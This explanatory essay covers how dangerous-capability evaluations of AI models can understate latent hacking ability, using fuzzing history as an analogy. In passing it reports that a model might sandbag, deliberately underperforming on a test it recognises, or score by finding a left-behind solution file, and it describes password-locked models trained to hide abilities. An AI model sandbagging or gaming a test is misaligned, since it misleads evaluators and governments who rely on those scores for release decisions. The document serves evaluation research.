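# How much dangerous capability stays latent until simple scaffolding elicits it

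## What elicitation is and why test scores can fall short of ability

Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of an AI model after its training has finished. It matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer systems, because developers and governments rely on those tests to decide whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs. A model may fail such a test because it lacks the ability, or it may have the ability but fail for a reason that a user could fix in an afternoon, for example by connecting it to a command line or letting it try again.

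### Models, agents and tests

"Model" here means a large language model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. On its own, a model can suggest a correction to a broken program, but it cannot run the program. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that lets it act. The scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer, feeds the results back, stores notes and applies the rules for retrying. A model running inside a scaffold is an agent. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government evaluators, describes an agent as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop and determines for itself how to accomplish a task. To fix the broken program, an agent can edit the file, run it, read the error message and edit again.

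Models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments usually a little shorter than a word. An agent's token budget is the number of tokens it may read and write on one attempt before the evaluator stops it. An agent that needs two million tokens to finish a job will always fail with a budget of one million.

Much of the evidence on hacking ability comes from capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles in which the solver exploits a weakness in some piece of software to recover a hidden string of characters, the flag. The flag might sit in a private file on a deliberately flawed website. A cyber range is a larger test, a simulated computer network in which the agent must carry out a long chain of steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, runs a range named "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's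 *More compute, more capability*, none of the models it tested could complete the range on a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures. Ranges have also become more realistic. The network in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, has no intentionally planted way in.

Scores depend on how many attempts the tester allows and how long each attempt can be. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a task one time in ten therefore has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so a count of tasks solved at least once is not directly comparable to an average success rate.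 *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on an OpenAI model by the security company Irregular, includes both measures. The model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once, and its average success rate on a separate set of longer scenarios was 59%.

### Latent capability and the elicitation gap

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists five families of technique. Evaluators can write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts. They can give it tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. They can have it generate several answers and keep the best one, or place it in an agent scaffold that guides it through repeated refinement. They can also have several copies of the model criticise one another's work or debate. AISI cites research in which such techniques raised performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase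 in training compute would. That range describes model performance in general, and the gain for hacking could be well outside it.

Latent capability is ability that a model already has but that a given test setup does not show. It is not a hypothetical category: Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that researchers have drawn previously latent abilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. The elicitation gap puts a size on the shortfall. It is the difference between the performance that a test measured and the performance that a stated actor, with stated resources, could get from the same model:

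gap(actor) = performance(actor) − performance(test)

A model's elicitation gap depends on who is using it. AISI says malicious actors differ in their technical skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field (needed both to write good prompts and to judge the answers), and their access to computing power. Suppose again that a model scores zero on the 20-hour range in a test capped at 10 million tokens. An amateur who can afford only that many tokens would do no better, but a criminal group that can pay for 50 million might be able to complete the whole attack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, extends the point beyond elicitation, noting that a novice, a trained expert and a state programme start with different money, infrastructure and access, so the same model brings each of them a different distance towards a harmful result.

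Test scores can also overstate what users can get from a model. AISI ran its December 2026 tests of the two Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and warns that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. Someone using the public versions might well get less out of them than the testers did.

Evaluators have to decide which actor to assume. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), sets the level at what "a motivated bad actor would carry out". Guidelines from the evaluation organisation METR (2024) aim at the ability that people could reach with "plausible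 amounts of post-training enhancement". None of these standards specifies a number of tokens, hours or people. The DeepMind paper acknowledges that there is always some further way to improve the score, so no clear boundary marks where elicitation should stop. Two evaluators can therefore report quite different gaps for the same model without either making a mistake.

This is also why a score means little without the conditions of the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that omits those conditions as a claim about "a testing configuration".

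### Why a failure proves less than a success

One success shows that the model can do the task in at least one setup. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on what the model can do. The success must be genuine, because a model can also score by finding a solution file left in the test environment. The bound applies only to the task tested, so a puzzle score is indirect evidence of how far the ability carries over to a real company's network.

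A failure is compatible with several quite different states of affairs:

- The model lacks the ability. It misunderstands a technical concept, for example, and no obvious change to the setup would help.
- It lacks a tool, or the scaffold is faulty. One of METR's examples is agent code that accidentally cuts off the end of the task instructions.
- The budget ran out first.
- The model refused. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a refusal in a hacking test gives the same score as incompetence.
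- It was unlucky. Models' outputs vary from run to run, and NAAIMES notes that some variation persists even at the setting meant to remove randomness, which is why the guide recommends repeated trials.

Bad luck is the easiest of these to quantify. A model with a 26% chance of success on each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty, so ten failures do not rule out a success rate that an attacker would find very useful. More attempts tighten that limit, but only for the setup tested, so even a thousand failures without the right tool would be little evidence of how the model performs with it.

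METR proposes sorting failures by how easily someone could fix them. "Spurious" failures, such as refusals, software bugs and wrongly set token limits, have an easy fix that works across nearly all tasks. The evaluator should fix them and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. "Real" failures have no obvious fix. The evaluator should try in good faith to remove them on a separate set of practice tasks, then count any that remain in the final test as failures. METR places tradeoffs between the two, where a fix for one task causes trouble on others. For example, an agent that checks every step avoids mistakes on short tasks but runs out of tokens on long ones. The scheme is sensible, though METR described it as informed guesswork and had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups. It also assumes that the model is trying. A model that recognised a test for dangerous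 abilities might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and its failures could look like "real" ones.

Safety decisions need an upper bound on what a model can do, but a test score gives only a lower bound. If a developer releases a model on the grounds that it cannot help a small criminal group take over a company's network, the developer is making a claim about every setup within that group's reach. Failures in the setups that the evaluator happened to try do not establish that claim. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of offensive AI, concludes that a developer's own evaluation is a lower bound, which an outsider can exceed with a better scaffold, more compute or different intuitions about the model's strengths. It recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the elicitation conditions.

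Researchers disagree about whether anyone can establish an upper bound on a model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that current methods cannot, because evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have elicited everything. They allow an exception in principle for misuse by people, if evaluators are better than attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities. Evaluators may need advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version without safety training, and they lose that advantage once the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) are public or stolen. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is more optimistic about misuse and compares the labour and skill of each side. A hundred full-time testers would probably outmatch all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try, but not the whole open-source community. On either view, an upper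 bound for misuse depends on a judgement about how evaluators compare with attackers, which test scores do not measure.

### Latent, tool-supplied and newly trained ability

When performance rises after someone changes the setup, the improvement can come from three places, and it is easy to credit the wrong one.

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. If it then succeeds with just a clearer instruction or a second attempt, without new tools or training, the ability was latent.

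When a model does better with a scaffold, the tools may have supplied the gain. A model that multiplies twenty-digit numbers with a calculator has shown that it knows when to use a calculator and what to type, but not that it can multiply the numbers itself. The same problem arises when a hacking agent's scaffold includes specialised security software. One rough check is to measure how much of the task the software can do alone or with a weaker model. The distinction matters less for judging danger, because an attacker can often get the same tools. The gain from tools belongs in the elicitation gap, but not all of it is latent ability of the model.

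Alternatively, further training may have added the ability. This is the hardest case, because fine-tuning (a short round of extra training on chosen examples) can either bring out an ability that was already there or teach a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can have the same score before fine-tuning. An attacker may need very little data and compute to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a new one presents a higher and more predictable barrier.

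Their proposal is to measure how much information the training had to put in. Feed the model n training examples in turn. Before each update, record how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's current predictions; the number is small if the model already gave that answer a high probability. Add these up, then subtract what n fresh examples would cost with the finished model:

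EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the model's loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ before it saw that example, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The remainder, called the excess description length, is the predictive information that the model absorbed. A large improvement from very few bits suggests that the model already had the ability. *Bits That Count* applies this measure to several families of models and finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level of performance, in many cases a few bits from a single example. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, so it remains unclear how cleanly the measure separates elicitation from teaching for hacking.

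An older experiment started with abilities the researchers knew were there. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore them fully. So improvement after fine-tuning does not show that the training created the ability. The method may be unreliable where no good demonstrations exist, for example when the model is more skilled than the people who would have to provide them.

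Software testing has a longer record of the same kind of discovery. Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. It takes little effort and little understanding of the program, and it has exposed flaws that had gone unnoticed for years in widely used software. It is a good first case for asking what AI tests miss, because nobody had changed the programs, so the flaws the fuzzer found were already there. Engineers can also count how many flaws this simple method found after more careful methods had missed them.

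## How fuzzing exposed flaws that were already in the software

The idea for fuzzing came to Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, while he was working from home over a dial-up connection during a rainstorm. Interference on the line added stray characters to the commands he typed. The noise didn't surprise him, but he hadn't expected it to crash basic programs. In the autumn of 1988 he assigned the problem as a project in his graduate operating systems course. The original assignment is still on his group's web page, *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*.

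### Counting crashes in Unix

The course project became a paper by Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, which a journal published in 1990. The team wrote a program called fuzz to produce streams of random characters, 1,000 to 100,000 bytes long, and fed them to 88 standard Unix programs, including editors, compilers and mail readers. After each run, a script looked for the file that Unix writes when a program crashes. A program failed if it crashed or if it hung, meaning it appeared to loop forever. Any other outcome was a pass, even if the program printed nonsense.

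This automatic check was crude, but nobody had to read the output or know what each program was supposed to do. A professor and two students could therefore test 420 combinations of program and operating system as a semester project. Of these, 118 (28%) failed, with rates for individual systems ranging from 24.5% to 33.3%. Some of the systems had already been through commercial product testing. The most common fault was an elementary one, where the program ran past the end of the memory set aside for its input. One bug came from the same programming habit behind one of the flaws that the 1988 Internet worm used to break into computers.

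People at Bell Labs, where Unix began, had seen something similar years before. In a message quoted by McVoy (2022) on a Unix history mailing list, Douglas McIlroy recalled that his colleague Dennis Ritchie once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in a standard directory. Many crashed, and "nobody was moved to fix the offenders". The Wisconsin team went further by counting failures systematically, diagnosing each bug and releasing tools that anyone could download.

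Miller's group repeated the test over the next three decades, with these results for command-line programs:

| Year | Systems | Programs that crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Six versions of Unix | 24.5–33.3% |
| 1995 | Seven commercial versions of Unix | 15–43% |
| 1995 | Linux | 9% |
| 1995 | GNU free utilities | 6% |
| 2006 | MacOS | 7% |
| 2020 | Linux | 12% |
| 2020 | MacOS | 16% |
| 2020 | FreeBSD | 19% |

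The 1995 repeat showed some progress. Sun's failure rate fell from 29% to 23%, for example, and Hewlett-Packard's from 33% to 18%. But *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) found that about 40% of the bugs reported in 1990 were still there in exactly the same form. Vendors had access to the details, because the group had given away the tools, the random inputs and a list of the faulty lines of code, and people had downloaded more than 2,000 copies.

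In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021) updated the same basic tools for the 2020 test and again found old faults, several of which had been in the code since 1994. They concluded that "things have not gotten better". The new test used much larger inputs, so the higher rates in the table do not show that things got worse. The earlier studies used inputs of up to 100 kilobytes, and three of the nine Linux failures in 2020 required larger ones. Without those three, the Linux rate would be 8%, about the same as in 1995, though the list of programs had also changed.

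### Random damage at scale

Most programs check their input and reject gibberish before it reaches the more complicated code, which limits what purely random input can test. When the Wisconsin group tested programs with windows and menus in 1995, random bytes mostly exercised the code that handled incoming messages, so the group moved towards random but valid mouse clicks and key presses. More than a quarter of the programs crashed or hung on the valid input alone.

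Mutation is an easier way past the first checks. The tester takes a valid file, such as a PDF document, and damages it slightly at random, so that most of it still looks right. Charlie Miller, a security researcher and not the Wisconsin professor, gave a well-known demonstration in 2010. His fuzzer was five lines of Python. According to WeLiveSecurity's *run its the fuzz* (2010), it changed one randomly chosen bit of a document at a time and opened the result in one of four widely used programs. Miller, Caballero and colleagues (2010), in *Crash analysis with BitBlaze*, give the yield:

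- In Preview, Apple's standard document viewer, he found between 220 and 280 distinct crashes. Apple's own automatic tools rated more than 60 of them as exploitable, meaning that an attacker could probably use them to take control.
- In Adobe Reader he found 30 to 40 distinct crashes.
- In OpenOffice he found about 70.

Charlie Miller himself claimed fewer exploitable bugs, about 20 in Preview and three or four in each of the other programs. Even these lower figures are remarkable for five lines of code used against large companies' products.

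By then some of those companies were running fuzzers of their own. *The Whole Nine Yards*, a conference talk on fuzzing by Morgan and Villamil (2012), cited a Microsoft network of machines that had found 1,800 bugs in Office and a Google campaign that led Adobe to make 80 code changes in its Flash player. Google also built ClusterFuzz to fuzz its Chrome browser around the clock. In 2012 it was running about 50 million test cases a day, and by 2019 it had helped to find some 16,000 bugs in Chrome, according to Computerworld's *Google open sources ClusterFuzz*. Chrome was not a neglected program, but *Open sourcing ClusterFuzz*, by its developers Arya, Chang and colleagues (2019), notes that memory errors often slip through "despite rigorous code review".

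### Feedback from the program

Testers who wanted to reach deeper code could also build inputs from the file format's specification. Charlie Miller's talk *How smart is Intelligent Fuzzing* found that, in one comparison on PNG images, fuzzers that did this performed up to 76% better than mutation. But they needed a lot of manual work in advance, and testers had to repeat it for each new format.

Coverage-guided fuzzing gets some of the same benefit without a specification. The fuzzer starts with a valid input, say a small image. It changes a few bytes, runs the program on the altered image and records which parts of the code ran, using markers inserted when the program was compiled. If the image reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for more changes. Otherwise it discards the image. Whenever the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input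 that caused the crash. This loop can run millions of times unattended.

A small calculation shows why the feedback matters. Suppose a program goes on to its main code only if a file begins with a particular four-byte marker. A random string of four bytes matches with probability 1/256⁴, or about one in 4.3 billion. Now suppose the program compares one byte at a time, and each correct byte leads to a new piece of code. The fuzzer can keep every partial success, and guessing one byte takes 256 tries on average, so the whole marker takes about

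4 × 256 = 1,024 tries

if every change lands on the right byte. In practice most changes land elsewhere and the number is higher, but it is still a tiny fraction of four billion. The advantage disappears if the program compares all four bytes in a single step, because a partial match then leads to no new code.

American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, made this method popular. Michal Zalewski, a member of Google's security team, released it in 2013, and it spread during 2014. The idea dates to at least 2007, when, according to Zalewski in AFL's *Historical notes*, his colleague Tavis Ormandy was using coverage to choose good starting files. That year Zalewski released his own fuzzer, Bunny, whose algorithm was "not much different" from AFL's. Bunny also tried to work out how each part of the input affected the program's internal state, which made it fragile, and nearly every new program needed an adjustment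 or two. It did little better than brute force, and he abandoned it.

AFL kept the feedback but dropped most of the sophisticated techniques. Zalewski cared most about speed. If a sophisticated tool is ten times more likely to find a bug on each run but takes a hundred times as long, it finds bugs at a tenth of the rate. He also wanted a tool that rarely broke and that new users could run without guessing at settings, so he gave them only three things to adjust. AFL was free, and it saved the input that caused each crash, so developers could verify a report by reproducing the failure.

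According to the American Fuzzy Lop project page, AFL found bugs in well over a hundred programs, including Firefox, Safari, Internet Explorer and OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web. But nobody at the time established which of its many internal tricks were responsible for these results. Zalewski called it "a collection of hacks" in design notes preserved in AFL++'s *Technical Details*. Years later, in *Registered Report*, Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues noted that many of the design choices were still untested, although practitioners agreed that the tool was effective and unusually easy to use.

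### Shellshock and Heartbleed

AFL suddenly became famous because of Shellshock, a serious flaw made public in September 2014 in bash, the program that interprets typed commands on most Linux machines. The first repair was incomplete, and Zalewski used AFL to find two further variants that the people rushing to fix bash had missed. AFL did not discover the original flaw, which was decades old, and by the time Zalewski found the variants, everybody knew which program to examine.

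Heartbleed, from earlier the same year, is a better test of how long a flaw can stay hidden when a simple tool could find it. It was a mistake in OpenSSL that let an attacker read parts of a server's memory. OpenSSL's developers released the faulty code in March 2012, and the flaw became public in April 2014. A year later the journalist Hanno Böck tried to find it again with AFL, using as little knowledge of the flaw as he could. Heartbleed caused the first crash, after about six hours on one machine (Boeck, 2015, *How Heartbleed could've been found*). Kostya Serebryany, a Google engineer, then found the flaw even faster with libFuzzer, a similar tool that comes with a widely used compiler.

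Zalewski was sceptical of the result, although it made his own tool, AFL, look good. In *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, Zalewski (2015) warned that people who set out to "discover" a bug they already know about can hardly avoid steering towards it unintentionally. He suggested asking whether anyone would have run the tool in this way, on this code, before the bug was public, and if so, why nobody had. One practical reason was that AFL accepted files and not network traffic, so Böck had to write a small program to bridge the two. Arnold (2015), replying to Zalewski, called the workaround clever but thought it would not extend far beyond the opening exchange of a few protocols. Böck himself thought that in early 2014, when hardly anyone had heard of AFL, it was probably not ready to find Heartbleed easily.

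Hindsight therefore makes six hours a best case, but the overall result is still credible because fuzzing had already found Heartbleed once. The flaw's two original discoverers were Neel Mehta of Google and the security company Codenomicon, which used a fuzzer built specially for the protocol. So specialists with the right tool could find the flaw in 2014, and a year later one person could find it in the same OpenSSL code in six hours with free software.

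### From single finds to a continuous service

In December 2016 Google announced OSS-Fuzz, which offers open-source projects the same kind of continuous testing for free. After five months it was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) report in *OSS-Fuzz* that 264 of these were potential security vulnerabilities. By early 2019 the count had reached about 11,000 bugs in more than 160 projects. The project page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, listed over 36,000 bugs and 10,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects as of August 2023. As of September 2026, the latest official figures were from May 2025, with over 50,000 bugs and 13,000 vulnerabilities.

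These totals overstate how many bugs were there at the start, because OSS-Fuzz tests projects as their developers change them and so also catches mistakes that are only days old. The first five months are a better guide, since most of the bugs a fuzzer finds when it first tests a program were probably there already. In those months, OSS-Fuzz found about 21 bugs per project, including five or six possible security holes, in software that volunteers and companies had been reading and using for years.

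### Why routine use took two decades or more

The delay depends on what counts as routine. Large vendors were running big fuzzing campaigns by about 2009 to 2012, roughly twenty years after the 1990 Wisconsin paper. Open-source projects got a free continuous fuzzing service after 26 years. The US government's *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021) included fuzzing 31 years after the paper. *SoK* (2024), a review of fuzzing research, describes fuzzing as a normal part of development for web browsers and the Linux kernel. Coverage guidance spread faster, reaching wide use about seven years after the experiments of 2007.

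Usability explains much of that second, shorter delay. Zalewski wrote both Bunny and AFL, and their algorithms were similar, but only AFL, which worked without adjustment, caught on. This explanation is Zalewski's own, but a survey, *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), also attributes fuzzing's popularity partly to its simplicity and low barrier to deployment.

Packaging cannot explain the first delay, because the 1990 tools were already free and simple, and their results were reproducible. Barton Miller and colleagues recall that reviewers of the original paper were "outright hostile and insulting". Many testing specialists still distrusted the method in 1995. Companies also had little reason to act. The 1995 study suggested that small utilities did not clearly belong to any department and that fixing them brought "little glory or marketing impact". Open-source code had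 a similar problem twenty years later. When Zalewski asked commercial vendors why their tools had not found Heartbleed, they said they had no time to work on open-source projects. He found this unconvincing, given the credit they would have earned. Google dealt with the problem by paying for the computing and offering rewards to projects that joined OSS-Fuzz.

Fuzzing could find some flaws with little computing power. A university department crashed a quarter of Unix utilities with 1980s workstations, and Böck needed only one machine to rediscover Heartbleed. Cheap computing mattered much more for heavily tested programs such as Chrome, which Google fuzzed with 25,000 processor cores.

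Memory-error detectors let fuzzers catch errors that don't cause crashes. A program that reads past the end of its memory often keeps running, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes misses the error. Heartbleed usually behaved this way. A detector stops the program at the moment of the bad read. The older detector, Valgrind, slowed programs about twentyfold, a serious drawback when a test needs millions of runs. AddressSanitizer, which Böck used, slows them by a factor of about 1.8. At Valgrind's speed, his six-hour search would have taken nearly three days, which is slow but still feasible. Finding Heartbleed therefore depended on having a detector, while the gain in speed made it practical to leave one on all the time.

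Finally, fuzzing could produce more crashes than anyone had time to examine. In 2009 the researcher Ben Nagy fuzzed Microsoft Word and got about 200,000 crashes. He sorted them into 61 groups but could not examine them all, and had to ask Microsoft for help. Four of the groups were critical security flaws. According to Charlie Miller and colleagues, a complicated crash can take a day to diagnose, and sometimes a week, so the 220 or more distinct crashes in Preview could have occupied one engineer for about a year. Automatic tools for ranking crashes helped only a little, and one of them rated more than half of the crashes it was given "unknown". A developer who already has a long list of bugs may not want a tool that adds hundreds more, most of them harmless.

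The obstacles to fuzzing changed over time. In the 1990s the tools were good enough, but vendors did not care. By 2010 large companies did care, but sorting the results had become the bottleneck. After 2014, AFL and then OSS-Fuzz made fuzzing available to people without a security team.

### Who gained

Attackers and defenders can run the same fuzzer, and for a long time attackers could often run it first. From 1990 anyone could download the Wisconsin group's list of faulty lines of code, many of which were still faulty five years later. The harm was probably small, since an intruder rarely gains anything new by crashing a program on their own account. Flaws in document viewers and browsers were more serious because these programs open files from strangers. At the 2010 Pwn2Own contest, researchers won prizes for breaking into popular products. Threatpost's *Respect The Fuzzer* reported that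 every vulnerability in the winning entries was found by fuzzing, which criminals could also have used.

Attackers also had less sorting to do, because an attacker can stop at the first crash they can exploit, while a developer facing 60 dangerous crashes has to fix all of them.

Defenders do have some advantages over attackers. They have the source code, which makes coverage guidance and memory-error detection easier to use, and they can test before release. The US guidelines recommend doing so because it "denies malicious parties use of the very same tool". The thousands of vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz has helped fix are the strongest evidence that defenders eventually benefited on a large scale. No comparable count exists for attackers, who have good reason to keep their finds secret, so we can't tell from the published record who gained more overall. The record does suggest that whoever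 ran the fuzzer first had the advantage. Until about 2010, many vendors left fuzzing to outsiders.

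## What fuzzing leaves unfound

A fuzzer usually finds most of its bugs soon after someone first runs it on a program. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.12 million sessions on 878 projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for at least a year. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects and the second in 20%. By the 26th session the share had dropped below 5%, and after that it stayed around 2%.

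The rate probably stopped falling because the programs kept changing. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs. If the developers had left their code alone, the later sessions would presumably have found even fewer bugs.

Crash counts can hide this flattening, because a fuzzer can trigger the same bug repeatedly in different ways. When GitHub Security Lab ran AFL for three days on Exiv2, a photo metadata library, AFL saved 374 files that caused crashes, which were traced to 15 bugs.

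### The rising price of each new bug

If a fuzzer has stopped finding bugs, the obvious remedy is to run it on more computers. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, worked out how much this would help. They used AFL and libFuzzer to collect more than four years' worth of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs:

- 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, with four runs of six hours each
- 25 programs from a Google test suite, each with a known vulnerability, with 20 runs of six hours each
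- six other programs, with ten runs of four days each, extended to 90 days for the XML library libxml2.

The experiments simulated extra machines by treating them as extra speed, so six hours on one machine stood in for 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and lose no time on coordination, which makes the results optimistic.

Even so, each doubling of the machines added only about the same number of bugs as the doubling before. This pattern accounted for more than 97% of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities found in the test suite. If each doubling finds one more bug within the time limit, finding ten more requires 1,024 times as many machines, so a steady flow of new bugs needs exponentially more computing power.

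Böhme and Falk illustrate the cost with Google's 25,000 fuzzing machines. Suppose these machines have found nothing for a month, and Google then uses 100 times as many, or 2.5 million, to find five critical bugs, which it fixes. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find five more in a month. So a defender who fuzzes first can make it very expensive for attackers to find more bugs, as long as the attackers use the same fuzzer.

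Extra computing power greatly shortens the search for bugs the fuzzer can already find, but adds few new ones. With 512 machines, the time needed to expose the same vulnerabilities in the test suite fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to less than a minute. This reduction follows directly from treating extra machines as extra speed, so it is not independent evidence.

Suppose each random input triggers bug i with probability pᵢ. As with repeated attempts at a task, the chance of at least one success in n inputs is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. That chance is small while n is well below 1/pᵢ, reaches about 63% when n equals 1/pᵢ, and is close to 100% soon afterwards. If a program's bugs have probabilities of one in 1,000, one in 2,000, one in 4,000 and so on, each doubling of the inputs finds roughly one more bug. Böhme and Falk simulated programs with up to 1,000 targets of widely varying rarity and got the same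 pattern. The pattern would not hold if all the remaining bugs were equally hard to find, or if only one was left.

The evidence is stronger for code coverage than for vulnerabilities, since the test suite had only 25 programs and the bugs in it were already known. Some programs also departed from the pattern. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, growth unexpectedly sped up, and the 90-day runs showed two phases. Extrapolating from the first phase would have underestimated the second.

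The exponential growth in the number of machines needed also applies to one particular fuzzer. Cornelius Aschermann, a practitioner whom Böhme and Falk consulted, pointed out that a bug's difficulty is not fixed, and that better mutation and feedback "can reduce the cost by orders of magnitude". In the model, a better fuzzer raises pᵢ, and making a bug 1,000 times more likely to appear helps as much as using 1,000 times as many machines.

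### Estimating what the same fuzzer would find next

Testers need a way to decide when to stop. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ending a campaign when it covers fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. A rule like this saves computing time but does not measure the remaining risk.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed a method from ecology to estimate that risk. Ecologists who trap insects in a rainforest never catch every species, but if many species turn up only once, the traps have probably missed many more. Böhme treated each test input as a trapped insect, and each behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, as a species.

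The basic formula is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War:

chance that the next input shows something new ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, and n is the number of inputs tried. Suppose a fuzzer has tried 1,000 inputs and seen nine behaviours. Four of them appeared 700, 200, 80 and 15 times, and the other five appeared once each. The estimate f₁/n is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, so the tester should expect the next new behaviour after about 200 more inputs.

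This works because each of the 1,000 inputs can be treated as the next input after the other 999. Five of them showed behaviour that none of the others had shown, so a new input should show something new about five times in 1,000. More formally, the chance that the next input shows something new is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all behaviours. The expected value of f₁/n is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same.

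Böhme tried the method on AFL's results for libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

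AFL's display showed the time since the last new path but not the estimates. That time was misleading, because a tester relying on it might have stopped at 12 hours, when new paths were still plentiful, and continued at 24 hours, when they were ten times rarer.

If no input has crashed the program so far, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next one will, because any crash would be a new behaviour. This limit applies to a single input, however, and AFL was trying more than 100 million a day. Over the next six days it found about 300 more paths, none of which led to a crash.

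Estimates of the total number of paths were less reliable. Böhme's formula adds f₁²/2f₂ to the number already found, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of paths seen exactly once and exactly twice. It estimated a total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. The second estimate made the campaign look 98% complete, but AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week.

One source of error is the assumption that the probability of each behaviour stays constant throughout the campaign. AFL violates this assumption because it keeps inputs that reach new code and builds on them, so the chance of finding a particular error rises as the campaign goes on. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this problem adaptive bias. Ten minutes into fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, for example, Böhme projected that AFL would have covered 71.7%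 of the code five minutes later. It had actually covered 83.3% by then, because it had suddenly reached new code. After ten hours, the projections were accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

Böhme and colleagues proposed corrected estimates, but these are hard to check because nobody knows how much code a fuzzer could reach in a large program. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) planned to generate artificial programs for which the right answer is known. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) still had the problem of not knowing the right answer in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*.

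### A bug can have a probability of zero

A more basic limit, which better statistics would not remove, is that the Good-Turing estimate describes only what the same fuzzer would find next in the same program, not what a different tool would find. Böhme states this restriction explicitly and compares it to a net's inability to trap species smaller than its mesh.

Suppose a bug appears only when a program opens a file larger than one megabyte, and the fuzzer never produces files that large. This fuzzer has zero probability of triggering the bug, so the bug can never count towards f₁, the number of behaviours seen once. After a billion inputs, the estimate could be close to zero even though the bug is still there. A fuzzer that produced larger files might find it in minutes.

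GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a flaw in libxml2 that needs an input of more than two gigabytes, but the fuzzer AFL limits inputs to one megabyte. Fuzzers typically give each input only a few milliseconds, so they miss flaws that take seconds to appear. A fuzzer can also trigger an error without recording anything new if it has no detector for that kind of error, as with Heartbleed and fuzzers that checked only for crashes.

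### Bursts between quiet periods

A quiet period does not necessarily mean that a program is running out of bugs, because discoveries can pick up again. In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, Ding and Le Goues studied 23,907 bug reports on 316 projects, filed between 2016 and 2020. They plotted the running total of bugs for the 18 projects with more than 200 each. Many of the totals rose in short bursts separated by long quiet periods.

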